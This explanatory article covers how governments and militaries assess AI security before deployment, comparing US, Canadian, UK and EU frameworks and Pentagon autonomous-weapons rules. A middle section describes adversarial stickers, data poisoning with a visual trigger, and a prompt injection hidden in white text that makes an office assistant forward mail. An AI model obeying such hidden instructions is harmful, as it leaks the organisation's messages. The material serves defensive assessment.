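# Assessing the security of AI and other new technology before government and military use

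## What assessment before deployment means and where it came from

Assessment before deployment means finding out what a new technology will do, and what an attacker could make it do, before an organisation comes to depend on it. In government, an official must then decide whether to approve a system, restrict it to certain uses or refuse it, before anyone has seen it in daily use. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made such decisions more frequent. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

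In one invented case, a ministry wants to give its staff an office assistant, meaning an AI system that reads, writes, searches or sends an organisation's documents and messages. This one reads mail and files and can send messages by itself, so it is an agent, meaning a system that takes actions with software tools rather than only answering questions. In a second invented case, an army wants a drone-borne system that recognises military vehicles in camera images. The official who signs for the assistant wants to know how often it garbles a summary, whether a stranger could get it to leak mail, and whether staff will stop reading the originals once they have summaries. Two professions that long had little to do with each other developed ways to answer these different sorts of question, one around legislatures and the other around weapons ranges.

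### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects and risks, made to inform a decision about it. It took institutional form in the US Congress, where members had grown uneasy about relying on the people who ran technical programmes to judge them. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). A House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, concluded that Congress would benefit from an early warning system for developments in technology. Daddario introduced a bill for a technology assessment board in March 1967, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974). The bill failed, but further studies and hearings on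 the idea followed.

This led to the U.S. Congress' *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which created the Office of Technology Assessment. Its basic function was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology. The staff were to trace cause and effect where they could, look for other ways of reaching the same goal, compare the effects of the alternatives, and point out where there was too little evidence to support an estimate. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on the governing board. The office could gather documents and expert opinion and pay others for work, but Congress forbade it to operate any laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities itself.

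The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service, many readers found the reports balanced and authoritative, while critics said that they came too slowly for the pace of legislation, that some showed bias, and that other bodies could do the same job. Congress never repealed the statute, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or budget. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final appropriation left the money out.

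Of those complaints, the one about speed matters most for AI, because a supplier can replace a model before an assessor has finished writing about it. The claim that others could do the old office's work has been tested only slowly. GAO began assessing technology at Congress's direction in 2002 and completed 16 assessments by 2019, fewer than one a year. (The old office's 750 documents include many short ones, so the counts are not directly comparable.) In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Its assessments describe what a technology may do and, according to GAO, offer policy options for promoting it or regulating its effects. One that began in May 2026 concerns AI in cybersecurity. According to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, the team is examining how AI has changed what attackers can do, how defenders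 use it, what difficulties they face, and which policies might help.

The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) shows how far the American idea spread. France founded its parliamentary office in 1983, Denmark in 1986 and Germany in 1989, according to a list by the German research institute ITAS. *Cross-European Technology Assessment* records that these three offices formed the network in 1990 with the British, Dutch and European Parliament offices. EPTA now has 12 full members and 11 associates, including GAO, according to its *Organisational rules*. Some are committees of members of parliament, some are units of a parliament's administration, and others are independent institutes. The German office is studying the potential and risks of AI agents, the class of system the invented ministry wants to buy.

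### Test and evaluation

Test and evaluation is the engineering practice of measuring a system, in laboratories and on test ranges, and judging what the measurements mean for its use. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (National Research Council, 1998) describes how arms buyers divide this work into developmental and operational testing. During design and building, engineers carry out developmental testing. They try out components, run simulations and check the product against its specifications to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. In operational testing, ordinary users try the complete system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its task.

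The Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, shows why it is worth doing both. The Pentagon's operational test office required soldiers to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them, as they would in the field. Missiles that had been carried this way failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed external harness, which the Army then redesigned. *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a GAO review of 13 weapon programmes, describes this case and that of the C-17 transport aircraft. The Air Force thought it unnecessary to test a mass parachute drop from the C-17 before approving full production. The test office insisted, and the drop showed that turbulence behind aircraft flying in close formation could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse. The Army had still not approved such drops at the time of the review. The test led to a restriction on the aircraft's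 use rather than its cancellation, and such restrictions are often the most useful result of an assessment.

The office that insisted in both cases was created because of a conflict of interest. In the 1960s each armed service ran its own operational tests, and the testers often worked under the organisation that was developing the weapon. In 1971 Congress began to require reports of the results, and the Pentagon told the services to set up test commands independent of the developers. In 1983 Congress created the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. By law, a major weapon programme may not go beyond a small first production run until it has completed its initial operational tests. DOT&E still approves test plans and publishes its own judgement of the results.

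The National Research Council explains why independence matters, in an account it admits is somewhat oversimplified. Programme managers are promoted for getting their programme to the next stage on time, so they have a reason to hold back bad news and to think of each defect as something they will fix later. Programmes in serious trouble may even have the smallest test budgets, because development has used up the money. A separate office does not solve this problem on its own. In 1987 GAO found that many of the new office's supposedly independent reports repeated the services' documents word for word, though the office later relied less on those documents.

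An assessor of AI needs both traditions because each covers something the other leaves out. A range test can measure how many vehicles the drone system finds on a given day in given weather, but it will not normally show whether, after a year, analysts have lost the skill of finding vehicles without it. A study in the style of the old congressional office might predict that loss of skill but could not measure the detection rate. The two traditions also overlap. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation for Pentagon testers, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) count a model as trustworthy only if it does its job dependably, dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and is likely to be used by people who will use it correctly, a condition that concerns the organisation at least as much as the machine.

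### Collingridge's dilemma

Both traditions face a timing problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

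In the invented ministry, the official could end a six-week trial with thirty staff by sending one message, but a trial that small and short would reveal few of the assistant's faults. Three years later, the official would know a good deal about the assistant but could do much less about it, because the ministry would have closed its filing desk and stopped training anyone to do the work by hand. Attackers make the problem worse, because a weakness can go unused, and so unnoticed, until the system holds something worth stealing.

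Collingridge advised decision-makers to choose options whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, rather than concluding that early assessment is hopeless. That means keeping alternatives open and preferring low fixed costs, particularly when nobody can tell in advance what a remedy would cost. For the ministry, this might mean a short contract, a second supplier and a manual procedure that staff still practise. Critics say he separated technology from society too sharply, and Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to determine who counts as affected by a decision.

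A further limit follows from his own test. Correcting errors as they appear suits an assistant that drafts letters, where most errors do little harm, but it suits a system that helps select targets much less well, because no later correction undoes a strike on the wrong vehicle. An official therefore has reason to demand more before approving a system whose errors are harder to reverse.

### Security robustness and its neighbours

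Security robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended and protects its data when someone is trying to make it fail. People often confuse it with three other properties, which the invented drone system can illustrate.

- **Accuracy:** the system labels 96 of 100 test photographs correctly.
- **Reliability:** it goes on working flight after flight, and the processor does not overheat on the tenth.
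- **Safety:** it does not cause unacceptable harm, whether or not anyone means it to. A drone that loses its radio link and drops onto a busy road is unsafe, however good its labels are.
- **Security robustness:** an enemy crew drapes patterned netting over an armoured vehicle to make the system label it a tractor, and the system still gets the label right.

A good score on one of these is weak evidence of a good score on the others. Accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If the system gets 4 photographs in 100 wrong, an enemy who learns what those 4 have in common, and can reproduce it, may be able to cause the error at will, even though the system is still 96% accurate on ordinary photographs.

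Official vocabulary does not always distinguish between these. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI in US national security work, defines robustness as the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances outside the intended operating conditions. This definition does not mention an attacker, so testing a system in fog would count as a test of robustness. The memorandum separately defines AI security as protection of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. Jordan and Sparrow, by contrast, use "robustness" in one place for resistance to adversarial inputs and in another connect it with worst-case performance. A buyer told that a product is robust should therefore ask what it is robust against and who tried to break it.

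### Why learned systems strain older methods

Engineers test a bridge or a missile harness against a design that specifies how each part should behave. In a learned system, the behaviour comes largely from data. Developers show a model many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit. No line of code contains the rule for recognising a tank, so a reviewer cannot check that rule by reading the code. Jordan and Sparrow note that this dependence on training data also makes the effect of corrupted data hard to trace.

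A single test is also less informative, because many AI models rarely produce quite the same output twice. The invented assistant may handle a message properly one day and mishandle the same message the next. If it makes a certain mistake one time in twenty, a tester who tries the case once will most likely miss it.

Learned systems also have too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Suppose messages are exactly 100 words long and draw on a vocabulary of 10,000 words. That allows 10,000 to the power of 100, or 10 to the power of 400, different sequences. Nearly all are gibberish, but an attacker can send gibberish. Ordinary software has the same problem, and testers usually cope by assuming that similar inputs get similar treatment. That assumption is less reliable for learned systems, because small and sometimes undetectable changes to an input can alter the output. Jordan and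 Sparrow conclude that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components". They expect testers to keep measuring, but think evaluators will have to go beyond the conditions tested and describe what a system can do, where its limits lie and what risks it carries.

Finally, the product may change after approval. If a ministry rents a model over the internet, the supplier may replace it a month later, and test results for the old model are then weak evidence about the new one. The White House wants contracts to stop suppliers from making material changes, without the government's knowledge and approval, to systems that US forces depend on. A small ministry may lack the bargaining power to get the same terms.

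All of this concerns the model, which is only one part of what an organisation deploys. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an article on military AI security, argues that hardening the model is worthwhile but not enough to secure the overall system. The ministry's assistant can access a mailbox and send messages, and that ability may make even an excellent model more dangerous than a mediocre one without it.

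### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model produce an error. The same article, *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, reports a demonstration by the US Army Research Laboratory in which stickers on vehicles prevented AI systems from identifying them as military targets in urban and forest settings. A person would still have recognised the vehicles as military. An attacker can do this by altering the object in the camera's view, without access to the computer.

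Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, an attacker could slip a few hundred photographs into the collection used to train the drone system, each showing a tank with a small yellow square on its turret and labelled "lorry". The finished model would recognise ordinary tanks but mistake any tank with a yellow square for a lorry. It would pass testing unless a tester happened to photograph a tank with a yellow square. The attacker could have finished the work years before the army opened its tender.

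Prompt injection is text placed where an AI system will read it, which the system then follows as if it were an instruction. An outsider might send the invented ministry a routine enquiry about parking permits, with an instruction at the bottom, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten messages in the mailbox to a given address. The clerk sees only the question about parking, but an assistant asked to summarise the day's mail also processes the hidden line and may carry it out. The outsider doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server, because the assistant receives both its instructions and the material it processes as text through the same channel.

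### From testing to a signature

Before testers can look for such weaknesses, they need a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. In the parking enquiry, the attacker can only send mail to the ministry. A dishonest employee of the supplier can reach far more, so that threat requires different tests. A red team, which is people or software with permission to attack the system, then plays the attacker. Testers often report the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve their goal. If the ministry's red team sent 200 malicious messages and 14 led to a leak, the rate would be 7%. That rate applies only to those 200 messages and that threat model, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

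Weapons testers knew long before AI that a system should be tested against a realistic enemy. GAO's list of the elements of a realistic test included forces that behave like the real threat and conditions in which the enemy uses countermeasures. The Pentagon's test office demanded realistic trials of one air-dropped anti-armour weapon against countermeasures and in all weathers. AI mainly widens the range of people who can act as the enemy, because anyone with an e-mail account can try to mislead an AI office assistant, whereas hiding a tank from a missile takes an army.

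Some risk always remains after safeguards are in place, and somebody has to decide whether to accept this residual risk. In many government bodies, an official accepts a system's residual security risk by signing an authorisation to operate, which allows the system to run. The official who answers for the outcome is therefore separate from the people who measure the risk. Testers can report that 14 messages in 200 caused a leak, but whether a ministry can accept that depends on what is in the mailbox and what the staff would do without the assistant. Even the Pentagon's test office only informs such decisions. GAO noted that the office cannot ensure that only weapons of demonstrated effectiveness reach full production.

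Assessment follows a rough order. The agency first settles which rules and standards apply to the system. Its assessors then write down who might attack it, what might fail without an attack, and who else would be affected. Testers try the system, first in parts and then in conditions close to real use, while others check its suppliers, components and surrounding network. Someone then has to judge how strong a conclusion the results support. After that, the official approves, restricts or refuses the system's use, preferably naming the changes that would require a new decision.

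In practice the steps overlap, and some later steps depend on arrangements made at the start. Testers do better work with the supplier's data, but Jordan and Sparrow warn that a buyer has to contract for access to a supplier's intellectual property. If the ministry waits until the red team arrives to ask for training records, the supplier can refuse.

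## Choosing a framework for a civilian agency

A civilian agency in the United States must follow two sets of rules when it uses an AI system. The AI rules cover how the system's output affects people. An older set, written for computer systems in general, covers whether an intruder could read, alter or disable what the agency runs. An AI office assistant can be almost entirely exempt from the AI rules and still need a full security review, so an official who reads only the AI rules may wrongly conclude that nobody has to check whether the assistant leaks information.

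The AI rules come from two memoranda issued on 3 April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, which also sets management policy for federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) covers using AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), by OMB's director, Russell Vought, covers buying it. Neither applies to AI inside a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons, military command and intelligence work, so they don't cover the invented drone system. They would cover the invented ministry's assistant if the ministry were a US agency.

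### Which uses count as high-impact

OMB applies its main testing requirements only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use qualify, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, detecting fraud in government services, screening job applicants, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not fit the definition. Having a person check the output does not by itself take a use out of the category.

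The high-impact label applies to a particular use of a product rather than to the product itself. If clerks read the assistant's summaries of routine mail and then answer the mail themselves, the use is probably not high-impact. It probably becomes high-impact if a benefits office starts rejecting appeals based on such summaries, even if the software is unchanged. Staff can gradually shift from the first use to the second without telling anyone, so Vought requires agencies to identify reasonably foreseeable uses before they buy.

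The definition's scope depends heavily on the words "a principal basis". A footnote in M-25-22 paraphrases them as "the primary basis", which would cover fewer uses because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one. M-25-21 is the governing text, so its broader wording should apply. Even so, an agency that wants to avoid the requirements can nearly always describe its AI as one input among many.

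The definition also doesn't clearly cover agents. Most of OMB's examples concern decisions about people or physical danger, whereas the worst thing the ministry's assistant is likely to do is send a file to the wrong person. OMB's list of protected interests does include information the government has marked as sensitive or classified, so an assessor could argue that an assistant able to send such information is high-impact for that reason alone. An agency could just as easily interpret the text to mean that it isn't.

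### What the assessor has to do

For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. Often it will be renting a model whose code and training data it cannot see. In that case, OMB says the agency may query the service and observe the answers, or give evaluation data to the supplier and get results back. The second method gives weaker evidence because the supplier runs the test on its own product.

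The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public.

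The ministry would learn a lot from all this about wrong or unfair outputs, but less about attackers. OMB lists deliberate manipulation of an AI system as one cause of risk. But it defines risk by the effect on decisions and actions, and expressly excludes the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that go into a model. The hidden instruction in the parking enquiry manipulates the system, but its main harm is a leak of input data, so most of that problem falls under system authorisation.

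M-25-22 helps the assessor earlier, while the supplier still wants the contract. Agencies must test competing products before award "to the greatest extent practicable", and the contract must let them continue testing afterwards. When agencies evaluate independently, they must use their own data, which should resemble the data in real use and be hidden from the supplier so that it cannot tune its product to the test. The contract must also bar the supplier from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without consent. The memo only encourages agencies to demand that a new version meet performance standards before it replaces the old one, and only asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. For an agent, these optional clauses may matter more than some of the compulsory ones, because a new feature could be a new way to send data out.

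The buying rules do not apply to common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, and this exception could exempt many office assistants. An agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. The rules would apply to the ministry's assistant, which was bought for its AI. A supplier that adds the same assistant to a mail program the ministry already uses could argue that they do not apply. Agencies must still report on some exempt products, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) asks for consolidated information on certain widely used commercial AI.

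### Waivers, pilots and relabelling

Only an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a high-impact use, and the officer may not delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary, and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. A pilot is exempt from the requirements if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it, but the agency should still follow them where practicable.

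OMB gave agencies a year to comply. From 3 April 2026, they were supposed to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the minimum practices. FedScoop, a federal technology news outlet, asked 28 agencies about their compliance for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither answered nor posted an update.

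Agencies hardly used waivers. They could more easily decide that a use was not high-impact, as the Department of Energy did for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that closely resemble the invented assistant. That decision may well have been correct, since most office drafting does not affect anyone's rights. According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a third-party edition of the government's 2025 data, agencies reported 445 high-impact systems and another 110 that fell into categories OMB presumed to be high-impact but that the agencies judged were not. Agencies thus decided that about one in five of these 555 systems were not high-impact.

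Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the border agency downgraded a traveller identity tool without giving a reason and removed the risk information it had published. The immigration enforcement agency relabelled a licence-plate tool as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025. The transport security agency, by contrast, raised one screening tool to high-impact.

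Officials continued to disagree about which uses of AI are high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), even though OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. In September the inspector general of the Small Business Administration found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, which was missing from the agency's inventory. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but managers said it was not, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent".

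By late 2026, many agencies had completed the paperwork, some of them late, and outsiders often could not tell whether a reclassification was justified or merely convenient. The process has a design flaw, because the agency that wants a tool also decides whether it needs testing, and the independent reviewer starts work only after the agency has decided that it does. Pentagon programme managers had a similar conflict of interest before Congress gave a separate office a say over their tests. An official who wants a credible answer could have the reviewer check the classification too, which OMB neither requires nor prevents.

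### System authorisation and the NIST frameworks

An information system needs an authorisation to operate, however the AI rules classify it. This requirement comes from federal information security law and an older OMB circular. OMB says in M-25-21 that accepting the risk of an AI use is separate from authorising the system, so an agency may need to sign off on both for a single AI assistant.

The method for authorisation comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Staff first rate how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, changed or became unavailable. They then choose matching security controls from a NIST catalogue of more than a thousand controls and enhancements, and put them in place. An assessor checks whether the controls work, an official accepts or refuses the remaining risk, and the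 agency monitors the system for as long as it runs. For cloud services, a government-wide programme called FedRAMP lets agencies reuse one security assessment of a supplier, though each agency still authorises its own use.

A ministry can easily misread such a cloud authorisation, which is evidence only that the supplier guards its servers, manages its passwords and patches its software. None of these measures stops the parking enquiry, though some other ordinary controls help. "Least privilege", for instance, means giving an account only the access it needs. For the assistant, that could mean access to one shared mailbox instead of every mailbox, and a clerk's approval before it sends a message to an outside address. It is hard for an assessor to know which of a thousand controls bear on AI, and to tell whether they work on a system that follows instructions in ordinary language.

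To help supply that knowledge, NIST proposed a series of AI overlays in August 2025. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. The proposal treats generative assistants, single agents and groups of agents separately, which makes sense because an assistant that only drafts text has no tools to misuse. Security offices can use overlays within the existing authorisation process.

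The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and serves a different purpose. It divides the work into four functions. *Govern* means deciding who is responsible and how much risk the organisation will bear. *Map* means describing the system, its setting and the people it may affect. *Measure* means choosing and running tests, and *manage* means acting on the results. A companion document published in July 2024 applies the framework to generative AI and lists 12 risks, including confidently false output and information security. For the ministry, mapping would raise the question of whether staff will stop reading originals, which no catalogue of security controls covers. But the framework sets no pass mark, so two agencies can both follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same assistant.

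An agency can sensibly use the AI framework to identify what might go wrong, M-25-21 to determine its obligations to the people affected, and the authorisation process to limit what an intruder could do. The same test results can serve all three if the assessors agree on the tests beforehand.

### When the government tests the model

Since 2024 the US government has also tested AI models directly, usually before any agency has bought them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, does this testing. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

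NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that more than 40 evaluations had been completed, some of them on then-unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can find out what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Specialists from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Any improvements developers make as a result are voluntary.

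In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the President told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how capable models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The government may therefore learn that a model is dangerous, but the order gives it no power to keep the model off the market. Two months later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that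 many details of a new government process for advanced models were still confidential.

A government test of a model is not an approval to use it. Suppose two ministries rent the same model. In one, the assistant drafts replies that a clerk copies into an e-mail by hand. In the other, it reads every mailbox and sends messages by itself. CAISI's result would be identical for both, but only in the second could an incoming e-mail, such as a parking enquiry, cause the ministry to lose messages without any action by staff. The ministries differ in their permissions, connected files, filters, standing instructions and staff habits, none of which existed when CAISI ran its tests.

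National security evaluators mostly want to know what a hostile person could do with the model, such as break into networks, whereas the ministry wants to know what that person could do to its own assistant. CAISI's tests of how easily outsiders can hijack agents are closer to what the ministry needs, but they do not use its mail or settings. Removing safeguards is right for measuring capability, but it means the tested version may differ from the one the ministry rents. If the results are classified, the official who signs may never see them.

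Model tests are still useful because a buyer with access to the results can drop a weak candidate early. A high hacking score also helps the buyer judge how much damage a hijacked agent might do inside the network, and so how tightly to restrict it. NIST added an evaluation platform in July 2026. An agency has to supply the mailboxes, the permissions and someone to play the sender of the parking enquiry, whatever platform it uses.

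### Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Under the Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before it uses a system to make or support administrative decisions. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Systems at level II or above need an outside or expert peer review. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and level IV systems also need the Treasury Board's approval.

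This scoring is more predictable than arguing over "a principal basis", but it has a weakness. A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards gets 15% taken off its impact score. A system at 52%, just inside level III, would then drop to level II and lose the requirement for a human decision, based on the department's own answers. The directive also applies to decisions, so it may not cover an assistant that only sorts internal mail, however much information the assistant could leak.

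The United Kingdom relies more on guidance and public disclosure. Its *AI Playbook* of February 2025 gives officials ten principles, including secure use and meaningful human control. Central departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record describes the tool, its risks and any assessments made. Publishing it could embarrass a department that made no assessments, but does not test the tool. Departments have separate security duties, and the government's AI Security Institute tests models. As in the United States, however, testing a model does not establish that the office system using it is secure.

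European Union law puts more of the burden on suppliers. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act uses "robustness" to mean coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and "cybersecurity" to mean resisting outsiders who try to change how a system behaves. Suppliers must address attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. This requirement is closer to security robustness, as the term is used here, than anything in OMB's definition of high-impact AI. For most high-risk uses, however, suppliers assess their own conformity without an outside laboratory. A public body that deploys such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, arrange human oversight and, in many cases, assess the effects on fundamental rights.

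As in the United States, the requirements depend on the use. The Act's high-risk list includes recruitment, public benefits, policing and migration, but not an assistant that summarises parking enquiries. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for listed uses to as late as December 2027, so a buyer should check which date applies before relying on them. Separately, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing.

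The Act does not apply to AI systems that public or private organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not cover the invented drone system if only the army used it to find armoured vehicles, but it would cover police use of the same system to follow cars. Likewise, a supplier of general office software keeps its duties towards civilian customers when a defence ministry buys a copy. The exemption removes the legal duty to test for poisoned data and altered inputs from the systems most likely to face such attacks, and leaves that testing to military rules.

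### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Binding or voluntary | What is tested | By whom | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (US) | Binding on agencies for high-impact uses | The AI in its intended use, and its effects on rights and safety | The agency, with an internal independent reviewer | The agency must stop the use, unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applies |
| M-25-22 (US) | Binding for covered purchases; some clauses optional | Competing products before award, and the chosen one afterwards | The agency, or the supplier under close monitoring | The agency can choose another product or use its contract rights |
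| Authorisation to operate (US) | Binding on federal information systems | Security controls around the whole system | A security assessor; an agency official decides | The official can refuse, or approve with conditions |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Whatever risks the organisation identifies | The organisation | The organisation decides |
| CAISI agreements (US) | Voluntary for developers | Models, mainly for national security capabilities and risks | CAISI and other government specialists | Developers may make changes; no automatic ban |
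| Executive order of June 2026 (US) | Voluntary for developers | Models' cyber capabilities | Government agencies, with the NSA's director designating models | No power to block release |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Binding on federal departments for administrative decisions | Likely effects and safeguards, through a scored questionnaire | The department, with peer review from level II | A higher score brings stricter conditions; no launch without an assessment |
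| Playbook and public records (UK) | Playbook is guidance; records are compulsory for central departments | No set test; departments describe risks and assessments | The department | Public scrutiny, but no automatic stop |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding by statute, with a military exemption | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other duties | Usually the supplier | Authorities can order correction or withdrawal and impose fines |

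## Choosing a framework for an armed force

OMB's rules for civilian agencies don't cover weapons, military command or intelligence, and the EU AI Act excludes purely military systems. Armed forces work from separate rules, and in the United States how much those rules cover depends largely on what the AI is part of. The Pentagon has demanding rules for weapons that pick their own targets, and a fairly specific manual for testing the image recognition software inside them. Fewer of its rules cover a language model that drafts orders or suggests targets, even though the White House wants national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay".

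### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). There is no agreed international definition of such weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, so the Pentagon wrote its own. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

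The hypothetical drone system could be autonomous, semi-autonomous or outside the directive altogether, even if the recognition model is the same in each case. If the drone is unarmed and only sends back pictures with boxes drawn round the vehicles, the directive does not apply. If the drone carries a missile and a soldier picks the tank to hit, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If it flies to an area, finds a tank and fires without human approval, it is autonomous.

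Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they must undergo realistic testing. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research and engineering for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

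Before development, these officials check that the design can keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the test plan includes possible enemy action. Before fielding, they look at the test results, operator training and monitoring arrangements. They also want a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

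Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act, covers notification of such waivers.

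The directive's definition of failure includes coding errors, operators' mistakes and enemy interference such as hacking, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against adversaries who adapt to it. An approved weapon needs a new review if the expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer fits. The army might therefore have to resubmit the drone system if enemy crews started draping patterned netting over their vehicles.

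The directive does not set a numerical threshold for "sufficient", however. The Pentagon explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not reducing risk as far as possible. Two conscientious reviewers could disagree about whether a recogniser that netting fools once in fifty attempts is sufficient, and the directive would not resolve their disagreement.

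### Where the categories blur

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the Pentagon does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode, so its classification depends as much on intention as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to attack.

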